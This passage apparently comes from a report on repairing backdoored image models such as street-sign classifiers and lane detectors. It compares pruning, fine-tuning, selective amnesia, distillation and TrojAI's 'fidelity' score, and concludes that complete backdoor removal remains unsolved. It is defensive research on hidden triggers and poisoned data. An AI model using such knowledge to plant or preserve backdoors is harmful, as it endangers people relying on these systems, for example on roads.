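If a scan finds a backdoor, the owner may want to repair an expensive model rather than discard it. Pruning removes neurons that are barely active on clean images, on the assumption that some of them respond only to the trigger. In the logistic example, that would mean deleting the input $z$. Fine-pruning then trains the pruned model on clean data to recover lost accuracy. The assumption fails when ordinary features and the trigger share neurons, as in the tests on lane detectors, where pruning damaged normal lane detection before it removed the backdoor.

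Fine-tuning on clean images alone is simpler, but attackers can prepare for it, and BadDet+ survived it in most tests on real signs. Selective amnesia (SEAM), which came out of TrojAI, is more drastic. It trains the model on clean images with random labels until the model has forgotten both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labeled images. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Random labels are easy to define for a classifier, but an object detector would need random boxes or something equivalent, and a lane detector would need random curves.

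Distilling the model into a new one with fresh weights on clean images removes most conventional backdoors. A less demanding version keeps the backdoored model and fine-tunes it to match a teacher's attention, meaning the parts of the image to which the teacher responds most. Reese and colleagues cite a study that neutralised backdoors this way with 5% of the clean training data. For a detector, the new model has to imitate boxes as well as classes, and it will also learn to miss any pedestrians that the old model misses without a trigger.

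TrojAI scored repairs by what it called fidelity,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $S$ is the attack success rate and $A$ the clean accuracy. A perfect repair scores 1. On the street-sign classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. It left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced accuracy to 71% on backdoored models. On models that had never had a backdoor, accuracy fell to 51%, so a carmaker that pruned every model as a precaution would ruin good ones.

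A single score may also not show which part of the repair failed. A fidelity of 0.9 could mean that the repair removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy by a tenth, or that it preserved accuracy but the trigger still works one time in ten, which is far worse on a road. TrojAI's repair rounds covered only image classifiers and language models, so they provide no scores for object detectors or lane detectors.

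Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved scientific problem. None of the repairs they tested can guarantee complete removal, and an owner can test only for triggers that somebody has already found. A developer that still has the training data and has traced the poisoned examples to their source can remove everything from that source and retrain the model from scratch, but a carmaker that bought only the finished model can't.
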